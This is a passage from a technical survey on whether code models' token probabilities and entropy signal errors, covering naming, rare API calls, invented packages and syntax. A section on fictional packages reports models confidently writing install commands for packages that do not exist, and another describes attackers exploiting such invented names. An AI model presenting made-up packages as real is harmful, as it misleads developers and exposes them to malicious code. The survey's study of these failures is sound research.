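| AUROC of average entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | 0.442 | 0.567 |

After tuning, both models were more certain about their failing programs. OpenCoder's average confidence in them rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and its average entropy fell from 0.48 to 0.24. The ranking of programs by confidence did not get clearly worse for OpenCoder, and it improved for DeepSeek-Coder, whose base version had tended to be more confident in wrong programs than in correct ones. Tuning can therefore change the level of confidence without making the ranking worse. Rescaling can correct the level, but an entropy threshold chosen for one version of a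 model may be useless for the next.

Reinforcement learning could in principle make token probabilities more informative. If the reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, the basic method changes the model in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[(R(y) - \bar{R}) \sum_t \nabla \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

where $R(y)$ is the program's reward and $\bar{R}$ the average reward. This raises the probability of programs that pass and lowers that of programs that fail. In the averaging function, `>=` would become more likely and `>` less so. The probabilities would then begin to predict what passes the tests, which is much closer to what a reviewer wants to know.

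As *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out, reinforcement learning rewards the whole response, but the update changes the probabilities of individual tokens. If a passing program happens to use the name `filtered`, the update makes that name more likely too. This should average out over many samples, but may not in a small batch. *STARE* (2026) reports that with one family of these methods, entropy commonly falls quickly and the model's responses become nearly identical. Low entropy and agreement between samples would then be weaker evidence of correctness. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) notes that a fall in average entropy during training can mean that the model makes fewer errors or that it has lost other correct solutions.

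Outside code, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, through successive stages of training. Confident errors became more common overall, and after the final stage, which used checkable rewards, they were nearly 14 times as frequent as in the base model. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested a more extreme case, using a code model's own token entropy as the reward instead of test results. In two of the runs, accuracy on LiveCodeBench peaked at about 15% and then fell to 13%, as the responses became much shorter. These results don't show how well token probabilities rank programs after reinforcement learning with tests, which matters most for current code models.

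### Access to token probabilities

Many users of commercial models cannot get token probabilities. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user in the thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* lost access to them after moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. A reply explains that OpenAI has not provided them for any reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering) since o1-preview. *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from 2026, describes this restriction as expected behaviour for the GPT-5 series. However, one user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* could get token probabilities from both models with reasoning switched off, except when the output had to follow a fixed data format.

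Google's policy is harder to determine. A developer in *Get logprobs at output token level* reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for log probabilities, yet Bouchard and colleagues computed token scores for three Gemini 2.5 models. Access may depend on the interface as well as the model. Forum posts are weak evidence and providers often change their interfaces, so a team should check its exact model and settings before relying on these scores.

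Even when a team can access a reasoning model's token probabilities, those for the final code may be less informative. If the model settles on `>` while reasoning, it may write that token with near certainty, and any doubt will be in the reasoning. A probe that reads the finished code through a small open model avoids the access problem, as the GPT-4o experiments showed, but the team still has to collect labelled mistakes from code like its own.

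## Names: free choices, copied names and rare library calls

Many language models of the early 2010s could not write most rare names because their vocabulary consisted of whole words from the training text. A single "unknown" token, usually written UNK, stood for everything else. *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2014) describes a tool that learned a project's naming habits and suggested replacements for surprising names. Rare names often mark code that does something unusual, so the tool was designed not to replace them all. It left a rare name alone where the context made UNK likely.

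Merging the rare names into one token also hid most of the uncertainty about them. Suppose a model gave UNK a probability of 0.9 and one common name 0.1. The entropy is 0.33 nats, so the model looks fairly sure. But if UNK stands for 1,000 equally likely names, the choice among them adds 0.9 × ln 1,000 ≈ 6.2 nats.

Today's tokenizers build rare names from smaller pieces, so a model can write any name and every piece has its own probability. What those probabilities mean depends on the job the name does. Two lines of Python can contain three different cases:

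```python
iam = boto3.client("iam")
result = iam.add_user_to_group(GroupName="editors", UserName="ana")
```

The code adds a user to a group through boto3, Amazon's Python library for its cloud services. In the second line, `result` is a new name, and many others would work. The name `iam` has to match the line above, so the model can copy it. `add_user_to_group` has to match a function in the library exactly, and the model must recall it from training. High entropy is harmless at `result` but a warning sign of an error at the other two names, and averaging over the line hides this difference.

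### One name, several tokens

Suppose the tokenizer splits the function's name into four pieces. With fictitious probabilities, and one alternative at each step, the scores might be:

| | `add` | `_user` | `_to` | `_group` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Entropy, in nats | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first piece, because the rest of the name is mostly predictable after `add`. The whole name has a probability of 0.58, but the geometric mean of its pieces' probabilities is 0.87. If only the first of $m$ pieces is uncertain, with probability $p$, the geometric mean is about $p^{1/m}$. For $p = 0.6$, that is 0.60 for a name of one piece, 0.88 for four and 0.94 for eight. Averaging therefore makes long names look safer than short ones, even when the choice of name was equally uncertain. The lowest probability among the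 pieces is 0.60 at all three lengths.

A wrong name can look just as certain as a correct one after its first piece. If the model had picked `attach`, it might have continued to `attach_user_to_group`, which sounds right but is not in the library. The later probabilities are all conditional on `attach`, so the three pieces after it could still score 0.99 each.

The uncertain piece of a name can come after the first. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Google's CodeGemma-7B wrote `get_application_health` instead of `get_deployed_application_health`. Both names start with `get`, so the choice between them comes after it. When several pieces are uncertain, the lowest probability among the pieces understates the doubt about the whole name. Three pieces at 0.7 each have a minimum of 0.7, but the whole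 name has a probability of about 0.34.

### New names

A program that introduces ten new names, each with three equally good options, has 59,049 versions that differ only in naming. None can have a probability above 0.00002, however good the code is. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) warns that a threshold based on token scores will therefore reject many correct programs.

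New names still matter to the people who maintain the code. Almost a quarter of the code reviews that Allamanis and colleagues examined contained suggestions about naming. Their tool's top suggestion for a name was right 94% of the time, so naming within a project can be quite predictable. Entropy on new names may be low in a project with firm conventions and high in one without them, but it doesn't measure how well the code works.

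One remedy is to score only the tokens that have to be right. For library calls, Jain and colleagues scored the function's name and ignored its arguments.

### Rare library calls

Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 Python tasks that use Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. Each prompt gives the imports, the variables and a comment describing what to do, and stops just before the call. To measure how familiar each call was, they counted how often its name appears in the relevant files of The Stack v2, one of the largest public collections of training code. They classed calls with up to 10 occurrences as rare and those with more than 100 as common. The published percentages imply that 205 tasks use common calls, 267 use rare ones and 150 fall in between.

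A call counted as valid if it named a suitable function and used a combination of arguments that the function accepts. The check did not run the code, so a valid call could still contain a wrong value. The table shows the share of valid calls for four of the twelve models:

| Model | Common calls | In between | Rare calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.66% | 78.67% | 38.58% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.24% | 70.00% | 34.83% |
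| StarCoder2-15B | 88.78% | 57.33% | 24.72% |
| CodeGemma-7B | 87.80% | 52.67% | 12.36% |

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones probably know more of the calls. The count is also only a rough guide to what GPT-4o had seen, since its training data is not public. Still, all twelve models, including those that did well on common calls, did far worse on rare ones. When GPT-4o failed on a rare call, it called a function that did not exist in 53% of cases, the right function with the wrong arguments in 34%, and a real function that did something else in 13%.

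The researchers defined the model's confidence in a call as the lowest probability among the pieces $n_1, \dots, n_m$ of the function's name:

$$c = \min_{j}\; p(n_j \mid x, n_{<j}).$$

Here $x$ is everything before the name. In the earlier example, $c$ is 0.60. They chose the minimum because it reflects doubt about a single piece better than an average does. They left out the arguments because an argument often has several acceptable values.

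This score was well calibrated on CloudAPIBench for a range of code models, and calls with higher confidence were more often valid. This result is the best evidence that rare names don't always make uncertainty measures unreliable. The models often got rare calls wrong, but they tended to give the wrong names lower probabilities.

Much of this success may come from separating familiar calls from unfamiliar ones. Sorting calls into common, rare and in between, and always predicting GPT-4o's success rate for the group, would give a Brier skill score of about 0.27, which is better than most of the token scores in earlier sections. These predictions would help a reviewer decide which calls to look up, but they don't show how well confidence picks out the wrong calls among equally rare ones. The score also doesn't account for arguments, which were the problem in a third of GPT-4o's failures on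 rare calls.

Jain and colleagues used the confidence score to decide when to add documentation to the prompt. Their system added it if the called function was missing from an index of real functions or if the confidence was below 0.8. With GPT-4o, this happened for 3% of common calls and 51% of rare ones. About 33% of GPT-4o's rare calls named functions that do not exist, which the index alone would have caught, so low confidence flagged roughly another 18%. Over the whole benchmark, the share of valid calls rose from 66% to 75%.

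Entropy can also reflect the rarity of a whole language. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) had two models write the same graphics-processor operations in six programming formats. On every operation, mean token entropy was higher for TVM IR, a specialised compiler format, than for Nvidia's widely used CUDA. The mean covers all the code tokens, so unfamiliar names may be only part of the reason.

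### Names copied from the prompt

Rarity matters much less when the name is already in the prompt. On CloudAPIBench, StarCoder2-3B made valid calls in 42% of tasks without help, 53% when the prompt included the right function's name, and 87% when it also included the function's list of arguments. Most of the gain came from the arguments, which the model also had to get right.

*Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (2025) shows how often models can invent function calls when they have nothing to copy. The researchers tested four CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder models, with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, on 200 snippets from an internal Huawei project. On average, the models invented 13% of the calls to outside libraries and 85% of the calls to the project's own functions. The researchers attributed the difference to missing context, because the project's own functions,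 unlike the outside libraries, don't appear often in training data.

Models may also copy from the prompt when they should rely on their training. In one experiment, Jain and colleagues added one function's documentation to every prompt, but it was the right function only half the time. The share of GPT-4o's common calls that were valid fell from 94% without the documentation to 55% with it.

A user can also supply a false name. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 impossible programming requests and gave them to 17 open-weight models with 7 to 671 billion parameters. Some requests named plausible packages that nobody had ever published. The models went along with 94% of the requests that named fictional JavaScript packages, the worst case, and 63% of those that named fictional Python packages, but only 14% of those that misspelled the name of a real package.

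Larger models did only a little better. The five models with at least 80 billion parameters still accepted fictional JavaScript and Rust packages in 85% of cases. One request mentioned `dotenv-vault-lite`, a fictional package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the test, replied with an install command, a list of options and a security tip.

The benchmark measured the models' behaviour and did not measure their confidence through token probabilities. The researchers call 66% of the failures "confident fabrication", which means only that a judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found no caveat in the answer. In another 19% of the failures, the model warned that the package might not exist or the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The judge's labels for this kind of behaviour are rough, and agreed with human labels in 67% of the cases the researchers checked.

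High token probabilities would not have been surprising here, because the request contained the fictional name and the model only had to repeat it. A high probability on a copied name is no evidence that the package exists. This is compatible with the CloudAPIBench result, because there the model had to recall the function's name, and a low probability on a recalled name can be a useful warning.

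### Packages that models invent themselves

Models also invent packages that the user never mentioned. Attackers can register such a name and wait for developers to install their malicious code, a tactic called slopsquatting. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated Spracklen and colleagues' experiment on five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages in these models' answers did not exist. In the original experiment, the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

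All five models invented the same 104 package names. Comparing the models' answers can reveal a mistake that only one model makes, but it might not expose these shared names. The overlap also suggests that some of the names are natural continuations for any model trained on public code. Each model wrote about 40,000 answers, though, so even a fairly unlikely name had many chances to appear.

The rate of invented packages depends heavily on the prompts. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) found almost no invented packages when modern code models answered realistic requests. Its count allows for libraries whose import name differs from their package name, such as `sklearn`, which developers install as `scikit-learn`. Churilov made a similar correction and still found 3.6% to 5.0%, so the prompts more likely explain the difference. In Churilov's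 data, prompts written by a language model led to invented packages about twice as often as questions from Stack Overflow did.

None of these figures measures how probable the invented names were, but experiments on decoding give some indirect evidence. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to recommend packages. Greedy decoding, which always picks the model's top-ranked token, reduced the share of invented Python packages only from 24.7% to 19.3%. If most inventions came from sampling an unlikely token, the share should have fallen by more than half. Many invented names therefore consist entirely of tokens that the model ranked first.

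However, the top-ranked token can still have a low probability, such as 0.2 when many alternatives share the rest. The published data may also contain a mistake, because the rates for sampling and greedy decoding are identical in all four languages for Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. That is hard to explain for random sampling at a temperature of 1.

Djire and colleagues also tried Nudging, in which a second model chooses the next token whenever the first model's highest probability is below 0.4. This should help if the first model invents names where its confidence is low and the second model is more likely to produce a real one. The share of invented Python packages fell from 24.5% to 11.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but rose from 12.6% to 33.1% for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. The result depends on both models, so it does not show how confident the first model was in the names it invented.

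A model could invent a name confidently by assembling it from words in the prompt. In a CloudAPIBench task, a comment asked for the latest upgrade details of a "compose deployment", and CodeGemma-7B called `get_latest_upgrade_details`. That function doesn't exist, and the right one was `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. Every word of the invented name was in the comment, in the same order, so the model may have been fairly sure of each piece. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (2025) looked for words in the prompt that were close in meaning to invented package names, and reports a match for 52% to 57% of the names, depending on the model. These matches fit the explanation, but nobody seems to have tested it by measuring the probabilities.

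A registry lookup catches a nonexistent package whatever probability the model gave its name. It no longer works once an attacker has registered the name, though this seems to be uncommon so far. Churilov found that someone had registered about 1% of the invented names within six months.

### Familiar names with new meanings

High probability is most misleading when a program gives a familiar name a new meaning. Python allows this even for built-in functions. After `len, print = print, len`, `len` prints its input and `print` returns its length. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023) put a swap like this before each of 1,000 functions from GitHub. They then calculated the probability of both the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and a version that used the swapped names correctly.

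Every model gave the wrong version a higher probability in every pair, whereas random guessing would rank half of the pairs correctly. The tested models included several sizes of GPT-3, Codex, OPT, CodeGen and FLAN-T5. Problem difficulty cannot explain this result, because both versions answer the same request. In the GPT-3 and OPT families, larger models preferred the wrong version more strongly, while the CodeGen models' preference changed little with size.

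Later models without step-by-step reasoning did hardly any better. Miceli Barone, Belle and Payani (2025), in *Program Semantic Inequivalence Game with Large Language Models*, showed models both versions and asked which was more likely to be correct. GPT-4o-mini was right 1.65% of the time and GPT-4.1-nano 2.80%. When prompted to reason first, they scored 1.90% and 14.35%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 94.0% on a tenth of the test set. The probabilities that a model assigns without reasoning first can therefore be badly wrong about code that a reasoning model judges correctly.

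Misleading names are common in real code, whereas swapping two built-in functions is contrived. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, asked small models to predict what short functions return. Meaningless names barely changed the models' accuracy, but misleading names lowered it by more than 10 percentage points. A 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was right 63.8% of the time with the original names, 64.2% with meaningless ones and 51.8% with misleading ones. For SmolLM3-3B, the figures were 45.0%, 44.0% and 34.2%. Bad names can also affect stronger models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names when it reconstructed deliberately obscured code.

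Le and colleagues also measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each response. Misleading names did not consistently raise the models' confidence in wrong answers. Confidence was higher than with meaningless names on 24 of 50 tasks and lower on 26. It was lower on most tasks for the two code models and higher on most for the two small versions of DeepSeek-R1. The researchers adjusted confidence separately for each model and test condition. If they treated each kind of renaming as its own condition, the adjustment would have removed any general rise or fall, so a nearly even split would be expected.

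Confident errors were most common when the new names were especially far from the original meaning and the model's uncertainty was concentrated on names. They made up 10% of answers in that group (8 of 80), compared with 5% (10 of 202) when both measures were low, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Accuracy fell more clearly, from 32% to 21%.

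## Syntax: confusing constructs, strict grammar and token boundaries

Grammar leaves a programmer fewer choices than naming does, so models can predict most of a program's syntax easily. In Python, for example, an `if` statement must have a colon, but a list can have almost any name. But "ambiguous" or "difficult" syntax can refer to four different problems, some of which raise entropy, while others can leave it near zero even though the program is wrong.

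### Four kinds of difficult syntax

Sometimes the grammar allows a prefix to continue in several ways. Suppose a model has written this much of the averaging function's last line:

```python
    return sum(kept)
```

The line could end here or continue with a division, an addition or a condition, all of which are valid Python. Entropy is high if the model spreads its probability across these options, but the grammar determines only which tokens are legal, not how probable the model makes them. If the model gives the end of the line a probability of 0.97 and the division sign 0.03, the entropy is only 0.13 nats, and the model will probably end the line early, so that the function returns a sum instead of an average.

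Other code is complete but needs a rule to settle its structure. In this Java fragment, an `else` follows two `if`s:

```java
if (member)
    if (total > 100) discount = 10;
else discount = 0;
```

Java attaches the `else` to the nearest `if`, whatever the indentation. A customer who isn't a member therefore keeps the old discount, although the layout suggests the programmer wanted to set it to zero. A language model predicts tokens, not the structure the compiler builds from them. Both readings fit the same tokens, so token entropy cannot show whether the model is uncertain about which one is correct. Braces would remove the problem, and in Python the indentation determines the structure.

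Atoms of confusion have only one meaning, but readers often get it wrong:

```java
int R = 3 + V1++;
```

This line adds 3 to the old value of `V1` and then increases `V1` by one. Writing `int R = 3 + V1; V1++;` does the same in two steps. The compact version tends to have higher perplexity, perhaps because it is less common. But a model could also assign high probability to such a line where the program needs the new value of `V1` instead.

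A model's tokens may also fail to match the units of the grammar. To Python, this line ends with three separate symbols, but many tokenizers merge them into one token:

```python
def main():
```

If a prompt stops after `def main()`, the model may give the missing colon a very low probability, even though the complete line is extremely common. The low probability comes from where the prompt ends, not from a lack of knowledge.

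### Surprise at confusing code

In August 2025, Abdelsalam and colleagues tested atoms of confusion on 72 pairs of short Java snippets. Each pair contained a confusing and a cleaner version of the same code. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only scored this code and wrote none of its own. The confusing versions had higher perplexity on all four measures:

| Perplexity measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Average over the snippet | 0.25 |
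| Highest value in the snippet | 0.39 |
| Average at the confusing spot | 0.42 |
| Highest value at the confusing spot | 0.45 |

By convention, an effect of 0.1 is small, 0.3 is medium and 0.5 is large. Five smaller models gave very similar results.

The signal is strongest at the spot itself because other tokens in the snippet can be even more surprising. In one pair, the highest perplexity at the spot rose from 1 to 555, but the average for the whole snippet rose only from 20 to 26. The snippet's highest value stayed at 2,661 because the token with that value was elsewhere. This seems to have been common, since the published test statistics imply that the highest value differed between the two versions in only about 26 of the 72 pairs. The effect size of 0.39 therefore describes roughly a third of the data.

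The researchers also compared perplexity with brain recordings of 24 programmers from an earlier experiment. They measured a response at the front of the head, 400 to 800 milliseconds after a programmer's gaze reached the spot. In ordinary reading, this response accompanies sentence endings that are unexpected but plausible. It was stronger at spots with higher perplexity among the confusing versions (correlation 0.47), but hardly related to perplexity among the clean ones (0.05). Perplexity and the brain response both reflect how unexpected something is, so the correlation doesn't show that the model or the programmers misunderstood the code.

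A tool could in principle use perplexity to find confusing code. Abdelsalam and colleagues searched for local peaks in perplexity and discarded those on types, names, control flow and punctuation. Their method found 46 of the 72 known confusing spots (64%), but it also flagged 27 of the 72 corresponding spots in the clean versions. A yes-or-no detector with these rates has an AUROC of 0.63. Some of the 27 may not be false alarms, since some clean versions may still confuse people. For example, the clean alternative to `12 & 3` is `0b1100 & 0b0011`. In total, the method flagged 115 regions in the confusing snippets and 112 in the clean ones, so counting peaks would hardly help distinguish the two.

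These results measure how improbable a model rates existing code, not how often it makes errors in code it generates. A rare pattern has high perplexity even if the model can interpret it correctly, and a common mistake can have low perplexity. To measure errors, researchers would have to let models write or interpret such patterns and check the results.

### From one spot to a whole program

*Can Perplexity Serve as a Cognitive Signal for Code Understandability?* (Rong, Sefidi Esfahani and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether the signal also appears in larger pieces of code. It compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's perplexity with how well people understood the code.

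For 50 Java methods, people's difficulty in answering questions correlated with average perplexity at 0.18 and with the highest perplexity at 0.23. For 20 Python and JavaScript functions whose output people had to predict, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.33. None was statistically significant, but the samples were so small that a correlation had to exceed about 0.28 for the Java methods and 0.45 for the other functions to be significant, so a weak relationship is still possible. In 171 changes that developers had made after a reviewer asked for clearer code, the older version had the higher average perplexity only 47% of the time.

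Extreme values were part of the reason. Conditions and loops sometimes caused spikes in perplexity, but so did names, type names, separators, literals such as numbers and strings, and words that the tokenizer splits unusually. For a typical kind of token, the 95th percentile of perplexity was about 75 times the median. Capping the values in each method at that method's 80th percentile reduced the ratio to less than 4. Capping makes an average steadier, but it removes informative spikes as well as uninformative ones.

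Perplexity also tended to be higher near the start of a snippet, where the model had little context. A method's score therefore depends partly on how much code comes before it.

Rong and colleagues plausibly explain why the earlier study found a clearer relationship. The earlier study used short snippets and measured the brain's response at a spot the experimenters had chosen, whereas in a whole method, different people get stuck in different places. For half of the Java methods, between 40% and 60% of the answers were correct, so it was unclear whether the method was easy or hard. Leaving out such cases did not make the correlations reliable, and neither did changing the model. On the 12 output-prediction tasks with a clear majority, median perplexity correlated negatively with difficulty for every model the researchers could run. Twelve tasks are too few to conclude much, but the result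 doesn't support using perplexity as a general measure of difficulty.

A larger study, *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026), also found no useful relationship between perplexity and code quality. It used five open models to compare the perplexity of 5,000 Python solutions to contest problems with their CodeHealth, a maintainability score that penalises problems such as deep nesting and very complex functions. Healthier code had slightly lower perplexity for some models and slightly higher perplexity for others. The researchers had already removed about 5% of the files because of extreme values, such as where contestants had typed enormous numbers or very long strings directly into their programs.

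The same models then rewrote the programs to make them cleaner, and tests checked whether the new versions still worked. Qwen3-Coder-30B broke 19% of the healthy programs and 28% of the others. But the original code's perplexity, length and CodeHealth score together predicted failures only slightly better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57 across the five models. CodeHealth contributed the most for every model. The perplexity of the code a model reads therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether the model will edit it correctly. Borg and colleagues did not measure the models' uncertainty about the code they wrote.

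### Near-certain tokens

Spikes can dominate the average perplexity of human-written code, but when a model scores its own code, the larger problem is usually the many tokens with almost no uncertainty. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, gpt-oss-120b wrote CUDA code for Nvidia graphics processors with a mean entropy of 0.058 nats per token. That is as much uncertainty as one fair coin flip every 12 tokens, with complete certainty about the rest.

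A strict grammar adds more tokens of this kind. Suppose the averaging function needs 80 tokens in another language instead of 40. The extra tokens are type declarations, braces and semicolons, each with an entropy of 0.01 nats. The model makes the same choices and the same mistake, but some of the scores change:

| Score for the faulty program | 40 tokens | 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean entropy, in nats | 0.045 | 0.027 |
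| Geometric mean of token probabilities | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Maximum entropy, in nats | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Top-5 entropy, in nats | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Both averages make the longer program look safer. Because the share of forced tokens varies between programs, this can affect ranking as well as calibration, and a wrong program with a lot of boilerplate can score better than a correct one with little. This may be one reason why averaged token scores were close to chance for two models writing SQL. For the same reason, a threshold chosen for one language may not suit another. Borg and colleagues cite a comparison of 1,008 files from GitHub in which perplexity across models was low for Java and high for Perl.

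However, punctuation is not always easy to predict. Cooper and Scholak (2024), in *PERPLEXED*, an early study of this kind, measured cross-entropy for each syntactic role in 49,325 Python files. They used SantaCoder, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and chose files under a licence that its developers had excluded from the training data. The table shows some averages for calls to functions from outside the project:

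| Part of the call | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Name of the function | 0.32 |
| Opening bracket | 0.91 |
| Name used as an argument | 0.20 |
| Comma between arguments | 0.87 |
| Closing bracket | 0.68 |
| Text string | 1.14 |

A cross-entropy of 0.91 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5, and 0.20 to about 1.2. Brackets and commas were harder to predict than names because they often involve a choice. After one argument, for instance, a comma means another will follow, while a closing bracket ends the list. Models were often uncertain about control tokens in hardware code for a similar reason. The averages for names are also low partly because the later pieces of a name are usually easy to predict.

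Nearly all of the ten syntactic roles on which SantaCoder had the highest cross-entropy were inside a syntax error. Cooper and Scholak take this as strong evidence that the model struggled with malformed code. But such code is also rare, and rare tokens generally had higher cross-entropy (the correlation between token frequency and cross-entropy was −0.32). The high values may therefore reflect unfamiliar text more than broken grammar.

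### Giving each kind of token equal weight

Top-K entropy leaves out most near-certain tokens. Another approach keeps all the tokens but averages each kind separately. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested this on five reasoning models' answers to mathematics and science questions.

When tokens were sorted by their characters, those of word-like text had a mean entropy of 0.54 nats, compared with 0.24 for punctuation and formatting, 0.16 for mathematical symbols and 0.05 for digits. The order was the same for all five models. An answer with many equations can therefore look more certain than one with long explanations, whether or not it is right.

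Entropy also varied with position within a word. When the tokenizer split a word in two, the first piece averaged 0.45 nats and the second 0.05, much as in the earlier `add_user_to_group` example. But leaving out the later pieces of words and numbers did not consistently improve the ranking of answers.

The equal-weight score averages the certainty $s_t$ of the tokens within each of the four categories, then averages the results:

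$$S = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{c=1}^{4} \frac{1}{|I_c|}\sum_{t \in I_c} s_t,$$

where $I_c$ is the set of positions in category $c$. For $s_t$, the researchers used the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth.

They evaluated the score on how well it ranked questions by the share of answers the model got right, and on how well it ranked correct answers above incorrect ones to the same question. On both measures, 0.5 is no better than chance.

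| Model | Between questions, all tokens | Between questions, equal weights | Same question, all tokens | Same question, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.767 | 0.807 | 0.674 | 0.684 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.772 | 0.793 | 0.647 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.772 | 0.796 | 0.656 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 4-26B | 0.724 | 0.724 | 0.568 | 0.591 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.655 | 0.682 | 0.531 | 0.550 |

Equal weights helped in most cases, but the gains were small, and the choice of test made a much larger difference. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the answers regardless of question, the original score had an AUROC of 0.80. When they compared only answers to the same question, it was 0.58. Pooling hid this weakness because about 99% of the pairs came from different questions. The experiments on code that score one program per problem may well have the same flaw.

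The study did not include code, but the averaging function shows why the method might be useful for code. Suppose the four categories are names, keywords, operators and punctuation. The function has only three operators, so the comparison would count for one twelfth of the score instead of one fortieth. It has at least 13 name tokens, so the first `kept` would count for at most one fifty-second. The buggy comparison would then contribute 0.027 nats to the score, more than the harmless name, which would contribute at most 0.021. Whether this helps with real programs would depend on how often their bugs are in small categories.

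### Keywords and values

Separating kinds of token can also help to explain why a model is uncertain. Alsamarneh and Alhussein (2026), in *Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation*, studied this in commands for configuring network switches. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to translate requests into commands for one Juniper switch. For the request to create a user account with operator privileges, the command is:

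```text
set system login user <user-name> class operator
```

Keywords such as `system` and `login` belong to Juniper's fixed syntax, but the user name is a parameter that the person making the request has to supply. A request can therefore be ambiguous because it describes the task unclearly or because it omits a value. Using another manufacturer's terms can make the description unclear. Cisco, for example, uses the keyword `sticky` for a feature similar to Juniper's `persistent-learning`.

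The researchers prepared 198 test requests with different amounts of each kind of ambiguity. They scored each word by the highest entropy among its pieces, then averaged the scores separately for keywords and parameters. Keyword entropy correlated with the ambiguity of the description at 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the information in the prompt and the number of samples. Parameter entropy correlated with missing values at 0.43 to 0.54. That correlation rose to 0.85 when the prompt included the general form of the command, probably because the structure was then settled and only the values were uncertain.

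This could make clarifying questions more useful. A system could ask for a value when entropy is high on a parameter, and ask the user to describe the task differently when entropy is high on a keyword. But the researchers report only how each kind of entropy correlates with its matching kind of ambiguity, not with the other kind, so it is unclear how well the method can tell a missing value from a vague description.

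A value can have low entropy and still be wrong. Alsamarneh and Alhussein give the example of `mac-limit 10`, which allows ten devices on a port, and `mac-limit 1`, which allows one. Confidence measured by agreement between sampled commands was also far too high. With 30 samples per request and without the general form of the command in the prompt, only 20% to 23% of the commands matched the reference, and the ECE was 0.56 to 0.59. These figures may make the results look somewhat worse than they were, because only exact matches counted as correct.

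### Less common notations

*Prior Knowledge or Search?* found that models were less certain in TVM IR than in CUDA, which unfamiliar syntax may explain, as well as unfamiliar names. Averaged over seven operations, the mean entropy of gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.058 nats in CUDA to 0.099 in TVM IR, and that of Qwen3-Coder-Next rose from 0.101 to 0.160.

The differences between models were just as large. Qwen3-Coder-Next had about the same entropy in CUDA, the familiar format, as gpt-oss-120b had in TVM IR. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, the average TVM IR program from one model would pass, while the average CUDA program from the other would fail.

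Higher entropy coincided with worse results in this case. Over several rounds of feedback, the number of working programs generally rose for CUDA and fell for TVM IR. However, the experiment did not test whether entropy could identify which programs failed.

### Prompts that end inside a token

Code completion often starts from an unfinished line, and the user may stop typing in the middle of a token. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem. Most tokenizers merge adjacent punctuation marks, so the problem can occur even when the user has typed a complete symbol. For six of the seven tokenizers tested, 50% to 68% of punctuation marks in samples from six programming languages ended inside a longer token. For the seventh, Gemma's, the figure was 16% to 33%.

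The problem arises because `():` is normally one token in the training text. Models rarely see `()` as a separate token followed by a colon, so they learn that this sequence is very unlikely. After a prompt ending in `def main()`, the model therefore gives the required colon a low probability, but after `def main` it can generate `():` as a single token.

Changing the token boundaries can greatly change the probability a model assigns to the same text. In an English example with a small Llama model, the phrase "natural language processing" had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ with its normal tokens. Forcing a boundary before the final "g" reduced the probability to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 30 million times lower.

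Xu and colleagues measured the problem in realistic prompts by asking models to copy a text and supplying the beginning of the copy, so that the right continuation was never in doubt. For code, they used 300 short Python problems and cut the copy off after a punctuation mark inside a token. They ran similar tests in Chinese and German. When the prompt ended inside a token rather than at a token boundary, the models typically gave the right continuation about a thousandth of the probability, and accuracy fell by 60% to 95%. Larger models did no better and often did worse.

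In one example, the prompt ended with `def reverse_words(`, and Qwen3-32B continued with `)`, leaving out the parameter `s`. When the prompt ended before the bracket, the model wrote `(s)`. A low probability for `s` in the first case would be misleading, because the model could copy the line correctly.

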